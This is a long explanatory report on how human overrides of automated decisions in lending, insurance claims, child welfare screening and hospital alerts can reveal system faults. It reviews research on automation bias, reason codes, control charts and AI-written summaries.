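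In a claims department, one publicised error could affect every examiner at once. Suppose an insurer's software wrongly denies a cancer patient's scan, a newspaper reports it and a manager emails the whole team. The first team in the earlier examples normally makes about 26 overrides a day. If each of its ten examiners overrode one more correct decision a day, the total would rise to about 36, close to the 38 it makes when the system's errors double.

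The timing and spread of the overrides can help separate aversion from a software fault. Aversion would probably raise overrides soon after the email and across many kinds of claim, including some that the error couldn't have affected. A software fault is more likely to begin with a new release and affect claims that have something in common. But if the email also prompts examiners to catch real errors they used to miss, both effects will appear together.

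It therefore helps to know what else happened that week. The OCC recommended that banks keep a chronology log, a record of events relevant to lending, and noted that many did not. A log for this purpose should include press stories, staff emails, training sessions and changes to bonuses, as well as software releases.

How a firm handles errors can also affect how often reviewers overrule the system. Züger and colleagues suggest that staff may become less willing to follow a system's recommendations if nobody identifies and fixes its mistakes, and less willing to depart from those recommendations if they fear serious consequences for a wrong decision. A lender that started punishing bad overrides could therefore see its override rate fall for reasons unrelated to the scorecard.

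### What to record about an override

To use an override as evidence, the firm needs to record its direction, a coded reason, the reviewer and the information the reviewer relied on. If only low-side overrides rise, the cause may be a sales incentive, and the firm can check whether the reviewers involved share a bonus scheme.

The information the reviewer relied on is the most useful of these for finding a broken system. Suppose an underwriter rejects an applicant the scorecard approved, citing missed payments. If the scorecard already counted those payments, the underwriter may be counting them twice. If the data feed failed and the scorecard received a blank, the underwriter is right and has found an incident. The two overrides look identical unless the record includes both the figure the underwriter saw and the figure the scorecard used.

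The firm also has to keep the system's original result and every later change to the inputs. The European bank's official records showed only the final rating. The trade-credit platform didn't save suppliers' slider adjustments, so Costello and colleagues had to infer them from the amounts lent. Some German advisers told Züger and colleagues that they processed unusual applications manually when the software couldn't accept the right data. Unless the lender records those cases as overrides, its override figures will omit some of the clearest examples of what the system can't handle.

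Reason codes become less reliable when reviewers choose whichever option is quickest. An underwriter with a long queue has little reason to read a list of 20 codes when the first one will close the case. Suppose underwriters make 100 overrides a month, five of them because the application data are wrong, and a partial fault in the data feed adds ten more such overrides. If everyone codes accurately, the data-error count rises from 5 to 15, a rise that would almost never happen by chance. If underwriters instead choose the first code on the list four times out of five, the count rises only from 1 to 3. A count of three or more would happen by chance about once a year even without a fault, so the lender would probably ignore it.

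Codes can also be too vague to help. Loan officers at the Swiss banks could attribute an override to "technical limitations of the rating tool", which at least points to the model, or to "bank-specific reasons", which doesn't show whether the model was at fault.

Reviewers also miscode overrides for reasons other than haste. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, an earlier study of 58,524 federal probation assessments by Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, used text-mining software to analyse officers' written reasons for 3,121 discretionary overrides. In 45% of them, the officer had given a policy reason, such as a sex offence or serious mental illness. These officers weren't taking a shortcut, because a discretionary override required a full written justification. The later probation study suggests that officers may have felt that ticking a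 box limited their professional judgement.

Reviewers should be less tempted to pick the easiest code if the list is short and the codes are specific and require about the same effort. A brief written comment can record details that the codes leave out. Each month, the firm can check a random sample of codes against the case files. If the codes are often wrong, a rise in one may reflect only a change in how reviewers fill in the form.

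## Why reviewers agree with a system that is failing

Reviewers who accept bad decisions can prevent a real alarm, because each bad decision they accept counts as an agreement. They may accept one even when the file in front of them contains evidence against it. Reviewers can also cause false alarms by overruling sound decisions.

Automation bias is one explanation, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows wrong advice. For example, an insurer's software recommends denying a scan, and the examiner denies it even though the policy in the file covers it. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. For example, the software passes a hospital bill that lists the same scan under two codes, and the examiner approves the payment but would have noticed the duplicate if the software hadn't checked the bill first.

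A reviewer who accepts a wrong result might have made the same mistake without the software, so acceptance alone doesn't prove automation bias. To isolate the bias, researchers compare people who have advice with people who don't, or record each person's judgement before and after the advice. For monitoring, the share of errors that reviewers catch most needs to be stable, because a fall in that share can hide a rise in errors.

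### The early experiments

Much of the early research concerned aviation. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it missed, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were fully reliable. In a later experiment, students made fewer errors of both kinds when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

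In a 2010 review of the evidence, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions don't prevent it. They also found that people check automation too little mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, as often happens in a busy claims department.

### Experiments with lending professionals

Recent experiments with lenders suggest a different problem. Professionals often reject good advice, and their overrides aren't well aimed at the system's mistakes.

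*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest such experiments, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers first had 528 members of the public play loan or job applicants. Each loan applicant received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI on the results. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" AI used neither characteristic.

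Next, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 choices between two applicants, with advice from one of the AIs or with none. About half made lending decisions and earned whatever one of their chosen borrowers repaid. The researchers warned those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without advice they had favoured women, but with the discriminatory AI's advice they discriminated against them. Even so, when either AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the experiment,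 attributes this low rate to algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

A bank couldn't have told from override rates like these which group had the discriminatory AI, though it might have assumed from them that its staff were checking the system thoroughly. The task was artificial, since real underwriters seldom choose between two strangers based on six characteristics, but it tested the kind of fault that regulators often expect human reviewers to catch.

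In follow-up interviews, participants saw their role as representing their employer and weren't inclined to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and said they lacked feedback on whether decisions had been right.

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) had 149 US loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, each judge 50 real loan applications after a practice round. An AI model predicted repayment correctly 82% of the time. The specialists were right about 68% of the time without it and 70% when they saw its numerical score. They did best, at 74%, when they saw only whether the score was above or below 50.

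Dreyfuss and Hoong focus on accuracy rather than catch rates, but their accuracy figures imply a minimum rate of false overrides. The AI was wrong in 18% of cases. The specialists were right in 74%, so they must have overruled at least 10% of the AI's correct predictions, even if they caught none of its errors. If they caught half of its errors, they must have overruled 21% of its correct predictions. With so many false overrides, a bank would find it hard to notice a modest increase in justified ones.

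The specialists had no information that the AI lacked, so they would have done best by following it every time. An underwriter who can check a payslip or make a phone call may do better. The earlier field experiment, in which loan officers questioned an AI's recommendations, is more encouraging. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports that the officers and the AI made better decisions together than either did alone. The researchers varied how much information the officers had and whether they could see the AI's reasons.

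Lu told ASU News that the improvement came from a fairly small number of well-chosen corrections, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators corrected the algorithm most successfully when the factors it highlighted seemed to contradict its recommendation. Showing them the algorithm's reasons made their overrides more accurate but not much more frequent, so the lender's override rate would have shown little of the improvement.

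More direct evidence may come from *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025), a registered trial in which a random group of a bank's loan officers could use an AI assistant. The trial was planned to run from September 2025 to September 2026, and one of its questions is when officers follow accurate advice and ignore inaccurate advice.

### How common is automation bias?

Whether an experiment finds automation bias seems to depend heavily on who takes part. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed experiments on AI that explains its advice, and counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used specialists on tasks outside their normal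 work. The rest tested specialists on realistic tasks and found much weaker effects. All four studies that found no bias also tested specialists on realistic tasks. The pattern is clear, although the counts are approximate because the subgroups of positive studies add up to ten instead of nine.

Several newer experiments also found modest effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found an automation bias rate of about 7%, counting cases in which people abandoned a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. That figure leaves out people who were already wrong before they saw the advice, so it doesn't mean that participants caught the other 93% of the AI's errors. Overall, the AI improved their performance.

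Groups can differ greatly in how readily they follow an AI that is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. On easy cases where the AI was wrong, the West Point group had about 60% lower odds of following it, after adjusting for age, sex and other differences.

Experts can also err by disagreeing with a system that is right. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), professional tutors and crowd workers answered questions about tutoring with help from an AI. When the AI was right and gave only its answer, the tutors were wrong 20.6% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the crowd workers.

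But even experts can follow wrong suggestions. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but about 46% of the time when it was wrong.

The survey does not show that experienced underwriters and claims examiners are safe from automation bias. Experiments usually last about an hour, and participants know their decisions are being studied. Researchers also include many wrong results so that they have enough errors to measure. The loan specialists saw an AI that was wrong in almost one case in five. An examiner may work for years with software that is wrong in one case in 25, or one in 200, so the conditions that reduce checking have much longer to take effect.

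### Seeing the system's answer first

A displayed score may act as an anchor, pulling the reviewer's own estimate towards it. An underwriter who reads that an applicant has a 3% risk of default may look at two missed payments and settle on 5%. Without the score, the same underwriter might have said 12%.

Anchoring on the AI's recommendation is a plausible cause of missed errors in lending, but the best available test with lenders doesn't support it. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this by showing their loan specialists the AI's result first in a random 10% of cases, and found no systematic difference in decisions or final estimates of risk. The specialists gave the AI too little weight whether they saw its result before or after making their own assessment.

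### Long reliability and rare errors

People who check a reliable system find few errors, so checking can come to seem pointless. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do several simulated flight tasks at once, including supervising an automated system. People detected 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it was constant. A credit scorecard that has worked well for three years is much more like the constant system.

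In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied 181 professional recruiters who each reviewed 44 résumés. Recruiters with a higher-quality AI put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately than those with a lower-quality one. They were also more likely to select the candidate the AI recommended.

Agreeing with a failing system may be partly a reasonable response to incentives. Suppose an examiner needs five minutes to check each claim properly and recognises every error. If the system is wrong on 4% of claims, the examiner finds one error for about every two hours of checking. At 0.5%, finding one takes nearly 17 hours. An insurer that paid a bonus for each error found would have to make the bonus eight times as large to reward an hour's work equally. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports a similar conclusion from research by Hamsa Bastani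 and Gérard Cachon, that firms may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to look for failures as they become rarer.

Rare errors are also harder to spot, even for someone who is trying. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered images, a task much like airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. An underwriter who almost never finds a wrong income figure may similarly stop looking closely at income, although reading a loan file isn't a visual search.

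In principle, this effect could help an alarm detect an incident. If errors became common, reviewers might catch a larger share of them, and overrides would rise faster than errors. But reviewers have to notice that errors have become common before they look harder. If they receive no feedback on the errors they miss, as participants in the Joint Research Centre's interviews complained, this could take a long time.

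### Quotas, extra work and pay

An examiner who must close 50 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has nine minutes for each. If the insurer raises the quota to 75 because the software seems reliable, the examiner has six minutes for each, and reading the medical records is an obvious step to skip.

The evidence on time pressure is less clear than this suggests. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, people under time pressure didn't abandon correct judgements more often. When they followed wrong advice, they may have moved closer to it, which would make their errors larger. The experiment recorded few cases of automation bias, so it may have been too small to detect a change in how often it happens.

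Reviewers may agree with a failing system because correcting it takes more work. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people annotated material with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Many lenders' systems probably create a similar imbalance, because an underwriter can agree with one click, while overriding requires choosing a reason, writing a comment and perhaps getting a manager's approval.

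Requiring detailed records of overrides helps a firm interpret them but may also discourage justified ones. A lender can limit this effect by also asking underwriters for a short reason when they agree. This would slow down every case, so a lender with a large queue might ask for these reasons in only a random sample of cases.

Pay can make the problem worse. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes overreliance to incentives built into the usual way of working with AI, as well as to the people involved. When the researchers paid participants for making independent decisions, overreliance fell and the combined performance of people and AI improved. A firm that tried this would have to choose the reward carefully, because a bonus for every override would encourage reviewers to overrule correct results.

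Reviewers may even avoid evidence of a fault. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans and could see an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

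The lender or insurer, not the company that built the software, controls many of these causes. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the EU's AI Act for giving the software's provider the duty to make people aware of automation bias. Making an examiner aware of the bias does not change the six minutes they have for each claim.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also lose the ability to judge cases on their own. The clearest recent evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop.

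In lending, the effect might take longer to appear and be harder to notice. An underwriter who learned to assess applicants before the lender bought a scorecard can compare its results with their own judgement. A new underwriter who has only seen scored applications may have learned mainly what the scorecard tends to approve. If the scorecard then begins to fail, some of its errors will look normal to that underwriter.

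### Do explanations help?

Many systems show reasons for their results, partly to help reviewers find mistakes. People generally find written explanations from AI understandable and convincing, but researchers know less about whether these explanations improve decisions (Bakdash and Kantarcioglu, 2026).

*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a research summary by the vendor Okoone, describes a large experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators screened nearly 50 entries to an innovation competition. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some also saw a written rationale. The recommendation alone improved the evaluators' choices, as measured against the decisions of four experts, but adding the rationale removed the improvement.

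The evaluators' decisions matched the AI's about 75% of the time whether or not they saw its rationale, compared with 54% when they worked alone. A manager looking only at overall agreement could not have told the group that improved from the group that didn't. The rationale had its strongest effect when the AI recommended rejection, and evaluators who saw it rejected more good entries. A lender would find the same effect especially hard to detect, because it can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

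An earlier version of the same research was more favourable to explanations. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane (2025) tracked evaluators' mouse movements and found that those who engaged more deeply with the AI's rejections on objective criteria overrode them more often, especially when they had a written explanation. So an explanation may help reviewers who examine it closely, even if it makes others more compliant. In the newer version, compliance was the stronger effect, according to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*.

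Other experiments found little effect or a benefit. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with help from a model. Also showing them a large language model's analysis of each case didn't significantly change their accuracy or how often they accepted wrong predictions. But in *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators at a large Asian microloan company made better decisions when they had both detailed information about the applicant and the machine's explanation.

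The two field experiments in lending most closely resemble an underwriter's work, and both favour showing reasons. The difference may arise because a list of factors can expose a contradiction, such as a low risk score next to three missed payments. A fluent paragraph that an AI wrote to justify its recommendation is less likely to include the evidence against it.

The faults an explanation reveals may depend on what it covers. The UK's FCA (2025) tested whether consumers could identify mistaken credit decisions caused by incorrect data or by a flaw in the algorithm's logic. Extra information about how the algorithm worked made people more confident about challenging decisions, but didn't always help them find errors. In *Credit where credit is due*, the FCA suggests that people may have had too much to read, or may have checked whether the algorithm followed its logic instead of whether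 the logic was sound. A claims examiner could make the second mistake if someone had wrongly left a procedure off the approved list, because the explanation that the procedure isn't on the list would be accurate.

### AI-written case summaries

Some systems now also summarize the case for the reviewer. In *Enhancing Trust and Safety in Digital Payments* (2024), experienced scam reviewers worked with a language model that classified transactions and explained its classifications. They spent less time on each review, and in 32% of cases the model gave reasoning that was missing from the human reviewers' notes. The reviewers also rated the explanations, but their ratings don't show whether they would catch a wrong classification.

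*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested AI agents that investigate suspicious payments and write up their findings. It warns against treating a written rationale as evidence of a good decision. The agents tended to give too much weight to how closely a payment resembled reference cases, and their reports could present that judgement as a reasoned conclusion. The study didn't test the reports on fraud analysts.

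A summary can also repeat the system's error, which is a more serious problem for monitoring. In the earlier example of a broken data feed, the scorecard treated a blank field as a clean record. If the summary uses the same field, it will probably report no missed payments. The score, the reasons and the summary then all agree, so the underwriter doesn't see the kind of contradiction that helped evaluators in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The credit report would show the error, but the summary is meant to save the underwriter from reading it.

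Two results that agree seem more convincing than one, but only if they can be wrong independently. Suppose a system is wrong in 4% of cases, and an underwriter believes that the summary is a separate check that supports a correct result 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. When the summary supports the result, the underwriter should estimate the chance of an error as:

(0.04 × 0.10) / (0.04 × 0.10 + 0.96 × 0.90) = 0.46%

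That is about one case in 217. But if the summary comes from the same data and always supports the result, it adds no information, and the true chance is still one in 25. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

A quiz experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) suggests how persuasive agreement can be. Teams answered questions with help from AI systems. When teams started with the right answer, wrong advice misled them only 1.7% of the time, but this rose to more than 10% when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer. If one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time.

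Even a modest reduction in reading could delay an alarm considerably. Suppose the first team from the earlier examples receives AI-written summaries and still catches 60% of ordinary errors. A data fault then doubles the error rate from 4% to 8%, and only the original documents reveal the new errors. If the examiners open those documents in one case out of four, they catch 15% of the new errors instead of 60%. The override rate then rises from 5.28% to 5.76% instead of 7.56%, and the average wait for an alarm on the daily chart is about 130 days instead of about 4.

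A summary from a different supplier would help only if it also used different data. It is safer to show the key figures directly from the original documents, next to the values the scorecard used. The underwriter could then see that the credit report lists three missed payments but the scorecard received a blank.

### When reviewers weaken before the system does

Firms usually record only the final verdict. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that agreement with an AI doesn't reveal how its advice influenced people. Recording the reviewer's first judgement would help, except when that judgement already matches the advice. In that case, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, we can't tell whether the person would have relied on the advice. The override rate can therefore be misleading if reviewers become less attentive during a long quiet period and the system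 then fails.

Suppose the first team's catch rate and false override rate both halve over two quiet years, and the system's error rate then doubles:

| Period | Error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | Override rate | Wrong results accepted per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4% | 60% | 3% | 5.28% | 8 |
| After two quiet years | 4% | 30% | 1.5% | 2.64% | 14 |
| After errors double | 8% | 30% | 1.5% | 3.78% | 28 |

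The number of wrong results getting through has just doubled, but the incident has also raised the override rate back towards its original level. A manager who had worried about the rate's earlier fall might think the reviewers were paying attention again.

If the firm's control chart still uses the original 5.28% as its baseline, the incident would almost never trigger an alarm. If it uses the most recent six months, the upper limit is about 4.8%, and the chart would raise an alarm in about 8 days on average. However, the recent baseline would probably have hidden the reviewers' gradual decline. The original baseline would have revealed it, because by the end of the two years the daily rate would fall below the lower limit of 2.28% about once every three days.

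A firm could run both charts, using the fixed baseline to watch for a decline in its reviewers' performance and the recent baseline to watch for a sudden fault in the system. Neither chart would reliably detect an incident in which errors rose and the catch rate fell at the same time, which might happen if a faulty data feed also supplied the reviewers' summaries.

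## What happened when real systems malfunctioned

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the system's errors. Two other studies examined accidental faults in working systems, one in a risk score for child welfare calls in Pennsylvania and the other in alerts in Boston hospitals. Neither study involves lending, payment fraud or insurance claims, so only some of their findings apply to those decisions.

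### A faulty child welfare score

When someone calls the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave its screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that scores each call from 1 to 20 using public records about the family. A high score meant that a judge was more likely to remove a child from the home within two years, or that someone was more likely to report the family again.

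If any child's score for removal was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". The screener could still override the label and decline to investigate if a supervisor approved. The tool gave other calls a score but no recommendation.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied what screeners did while a software fault gave the model wrong inputs. Some database queries returned zero when they should have returned a count or a "yes". A family with a long history could therefore look like a family with none, much as the blank field in the earlier lending example hid missed payments.

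The researchers later recalculated the scores from the stored records and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen. A recalculated score can differ from the one the tool should have shown, because a family's records can change as a case develops. For example, the county may identify a different person as the perpetrator. But the fault probably caused most of the large differences between the recalculated scores and the ones the screeners saw.

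Screeners weren't just following the score. Among calls with a shown score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. They declined to investigate 34% of all the calls that the tool labelled mandatory, and 43% of those that shouldn't have had the label.

Some evidence also suggests that the screeners were right. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the caseworkers who investigate calls never see the score, so their decisions are a fairly independent check. In the same 11 to 15 band, the county offered services to the family in more than half of the investigated calls with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others. There is no such check on the calls that screeners declined to investigate.

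### Why the screeners could correct the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the main reason is that screeners could still see the underlying records. The model received a zero, but the screener could look up the family's history and find the correct entry. Many screeners had also learned to assess calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret those records without a score.

They also had time to look. A typical call took 30 to 60 minutes to process, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), while the claims examiner in the earlier example had nine minutes per claim, then six after the insurer raised the quota.

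An underwriter who has a credit report and payslips, and is given enough time to read them, is in a similar position to these screeners. The lending professionals in the European Commission's experiment had no separate records to consult, which may be one reason they followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice.

The advantage of experience may fade as experienced staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less-experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made these decisions before the tool arrived. A lender that has used a scorecard for 20 years may have few underwriters left who have worked without one.

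### A second look at the same fault

In 2022 the same researchers published a more careful analysis. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova examined 10,946 calls from August 2016 to December 2017. The shown score matched the recalculated one in only 22% of them. It was too low in 53% and too high in 24%, although many of the differences were small. The errors in the mandatory label went almost entirely in one direction:

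| Mandatory label | Calls |
|---|---|
| Correctly shown | 891 |
| Missing when it should have appeared | 1,958 |
| Shown when it should not have appeared | 41 |
| Correctly absent | 8,056 |

The tool failed to label 69% of the calls it should have labelled. Screeners investigated these calls about as often as correctly labelled ones, which is strong evidence that they didn't depend on the tool's label.

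The reanalysis also compared calls with the same recalculated score, adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the shown score had been too low than when it had been correct. A falsely low score should not make anyone more likely to investigate, so the fault probably didn't affect calls at random. The underestimated calls seem to have been riskier than their recalculated scores indicated, and investigations of them were also more likely to lead to services or a reopened case.

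We therefore can't tell how much of the difference between 60% and 30% came from screeners spotting something wrong, and how much from their ordinary judgement of riskier calls. We could separate the two by working out which wrong scores the fault would have given to calls from before August 2016, but neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault.

The evidence on wrongly labelled calls is weaker and less encouraging. Screeners seem to have investigated these calls more often than similar unlabelled calls, and the investigations seem to have led to services less often. Fogliato and colleagues see this as a hint of automation bias, possibly because declining a labelled call required a supervisor's approval, but they couldn't be sure with only 41 such calls.

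The small number also casts doubt on the 57% figure in the original study. If that figure came from about 41 calls, its margin of error would run from roughly 42% to 72%, which includes the 66% for all labelled calls. The comparison closest to an ordinary override rate is therefore the least reliable result in either paper.

### Would an override chart have found the fault?

Fogliato and colleagues report that the county discovered the fault some time after the tool went into use, but they do not say how. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have detected it if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that screeners did not detect it. If so, they were correcting individual calls without realising that the tool was broken.

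The county had safeguards. Before launch, researchers checked that the county's system gave the same scores as their own version of the model. That test used historical records, so it could easily have missed a fault in live database queries. Managers reviewed monthly quality reports from the start. By April 2019 screeners could report scores that looked wrong, and the county said screeners, supervisors and outside evaluators had all raised issues with the tool.

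The tool also initially gave newborns a score of 0, a fault that lasted only about four months before the county corrected it at the end of November 2016. The scale runs from 1 to 20, so a 0 was probably easier to notice than a 9 that should have been a 14.

A chart of overrides would have been a poor way to find the main fault, which was that calls wrongly lost their labels. When a screener investigated one of these calls, there was no recommendation to reverse, so the correct decision didn't count as an override. Only the 41 wrong labels could produce justified overrides, and missing labels outnumbered them 48 to 1.

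Staff also often overrode the label when it was correct. They disagreed with the tool's scores about a third of the time in its early years, according to research reported in WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. If we take the original study's figures at face value, staff overrode 43% of wrong labels and about 34% of correct ones. If a new fault raised the share of wrong labels from 4% to 50%, the overall override rate would rise only from about 34% to 38%. The tool showed about 55 labels a month, so a monthly three-sigma chart would take about eight years on average to raise an alarm.

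A chart of how often screeners investigated calls in each band of displayed scores would have been much more sensitive. Suppose 150 calls a month score between 11 and 15, and screeners normally investigate 30% of them. If a fault makes half of those scores too low, and screeners investigate 60% of the affected calls, the overall rate for the band rises to 45%. A monthly three-sigma chart would have a better than 80% chance of raising an alarm in the first month.

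However, the county would have needed a period of correct scores to set the baseline, and it may never have had one. The reanalysis found wrong scores in calls from as early as the winter after the launch. A single chart for all calls wouldn't have helped either, because the county investigated as many calls as its resources allowed. The overall investigation rate therefore stayed fairly stable even as screeners changed which calls they chose.

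A lender could use the same kind of chart for its referral band by tracking the approval rate at each score. The chart would work less well for card fraud, because fraud analysts see only alerts, while Allegheny's screeners made a decision on every call in the study, including those with low scores.

### Disagreement without suspicion

Even when people disagree with a wrong score, they may not suspect that the tool is faulty. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' meetings about 207 reports of possible maltreatment in Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a similar tool. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the score.

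The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but tended to discount middling scores and any that differed from their own view. They explained the differences by saying that the algorithm put too much weight on the past or lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

If Allegheny's screeners treated middling scores the same way, they would have investigated the riskier calls in the 11 to 15 band whether the scores were right or wrong. This would protect children from a faulty score but make the fault harder to find. Reviewers can plausibly explain almost any disagreement by saying "The algorithm doesn't know the context", even when a broken database query caused it. An underwriter who often says the same about a scorecard may correct its mistakes for months without reporting a problem.

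### Angry comments about hospital alerts

Hospitals have tested a more direct source of evidence, the comments people write when they override a system. Hospital software checks patients' records against rules and alerts a doctor or nurse when a record meets a rule's conditions. They can override the alert and, in many systems, type a comment.

Clinical alert rules often break. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that faults often last a long time and that missing alerts are particularly hard to notice. Common causes include software upgrades, changes to codes or data fields, and accidental edits to the rules. An insurer's claims rules could break for any of these reasons.

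A student researcher at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, happened to notice that some of the comments on alert overrides sounded very frustrated. This led to the study reported in *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018). Over almost two years, 282 rules had triggered an alert, and 120 of them had at least ten comments. For each of these 120 rules, a reviewer read up to 50 comments and checked them against the patients' charts and the rule's logic.

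The reviewer classed a rule as broken if at least one alert had appeared contrary to the rule's stated logic, and as improvable if the logic worked as written but ignored important information in the chart. The reviewer classed 62 rules as broken and 13 as improvable, and found no fault in the other 45. The 75 faulty rules made up more than a quarter of all those in use, and some of the rules that drew few comments may also have been faulty.

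One broken rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients who were already taking one, carvedilol. The software had put carvedilol in a different drug class, which the rule didn't check. Doctors responded with comments such as "He is on beta blocker!" and "you are stupid". This error closely resembles the earlier example of an insurer that leaves a covered procedure off its approved list.

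Another rule was meant to warn of low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin. It also issued an alert when the laboratory entered a word, such as "hemolyzed", instead of a number. After the hospital group fixed this, the rule's alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

### How to find the broken rules

Reading every comment takes time, so Aaron and colleagues tested three ways to decide which rules to check first. They measured each with the AUC, as in the probation study. Here the AUC is the chance that a faulty rule ranks above a sound one, so 0.5 is no better than a random order.

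| Rules ranked by | AUC | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| How often alerts drew a comment | 0.487 | 8 |
| Share of comments with irritated wording | 0.723 | 16 |
| Share of comments that a trained classifier flagged | 0.738 | 17 |

Ranking rules by the frequency of comments did no better than a random order, which would put 12 or 13 faulty rules in the top 20. The irritated-wording method used a list of words, phrases and punctuation that seemed to express annoyance. The classifier learned from comments that a person had marked as worth investigating. It did only slightly better than the list and took much more work to set up.

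The study didn't test whether override rates can identify broken rules. It measured frequency by dividing the number of comments by the number of alerts. People can override an alert without commenting, so a rule with a very high override rate could have had few comments.

The study probably overstates how well the two methods based on wording work. The reviewer looked for faults by following up comments, so a rule whose users complained clearly was more likely to end up in the "broken" group. Aaron and colleagues acknowledge that the methods predict which rules a reviewer would investigate, rather than which rules are faulty. A fairer test would check every rule for faults without reading the comments first.

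Comments still have a major advantage over a control chart because they don't need a baseline. Even if the carvedilol error had been in the rule from the first day, with a steady rate of alerts and overrides, a doctor's comment would have pointed to it. A comment can also suggest the cause, whereas a chart shows only when something changed.

### Comments in daily use

The Boston group decided its comments, which averaged 25 characters, were short enough for staff to read every day. It began sending the team that maintains the rules a daily email of the comments, with the irritated ones highlighted.

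*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked at the same group, now called Mass General Brigham, and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One comment that a patient had "already received beta blocker" led to the discovery that another rule had also left out carvedilol. Correcting the rule reduced its alerts by 97%.

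Both organizations also put smiling, neutral and frowning faces on each alert so that users could send feedback directly to the team. At one organization, someone accidentally released a test version of an alert about a rare drug interaction, and it appeared for every adult patient. Complaints arrived within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team fixed the alert within four hours of its release. By then it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters, compared with a normal average of 1.5 a day. The ordinary IT help desk also received a report, but much later.

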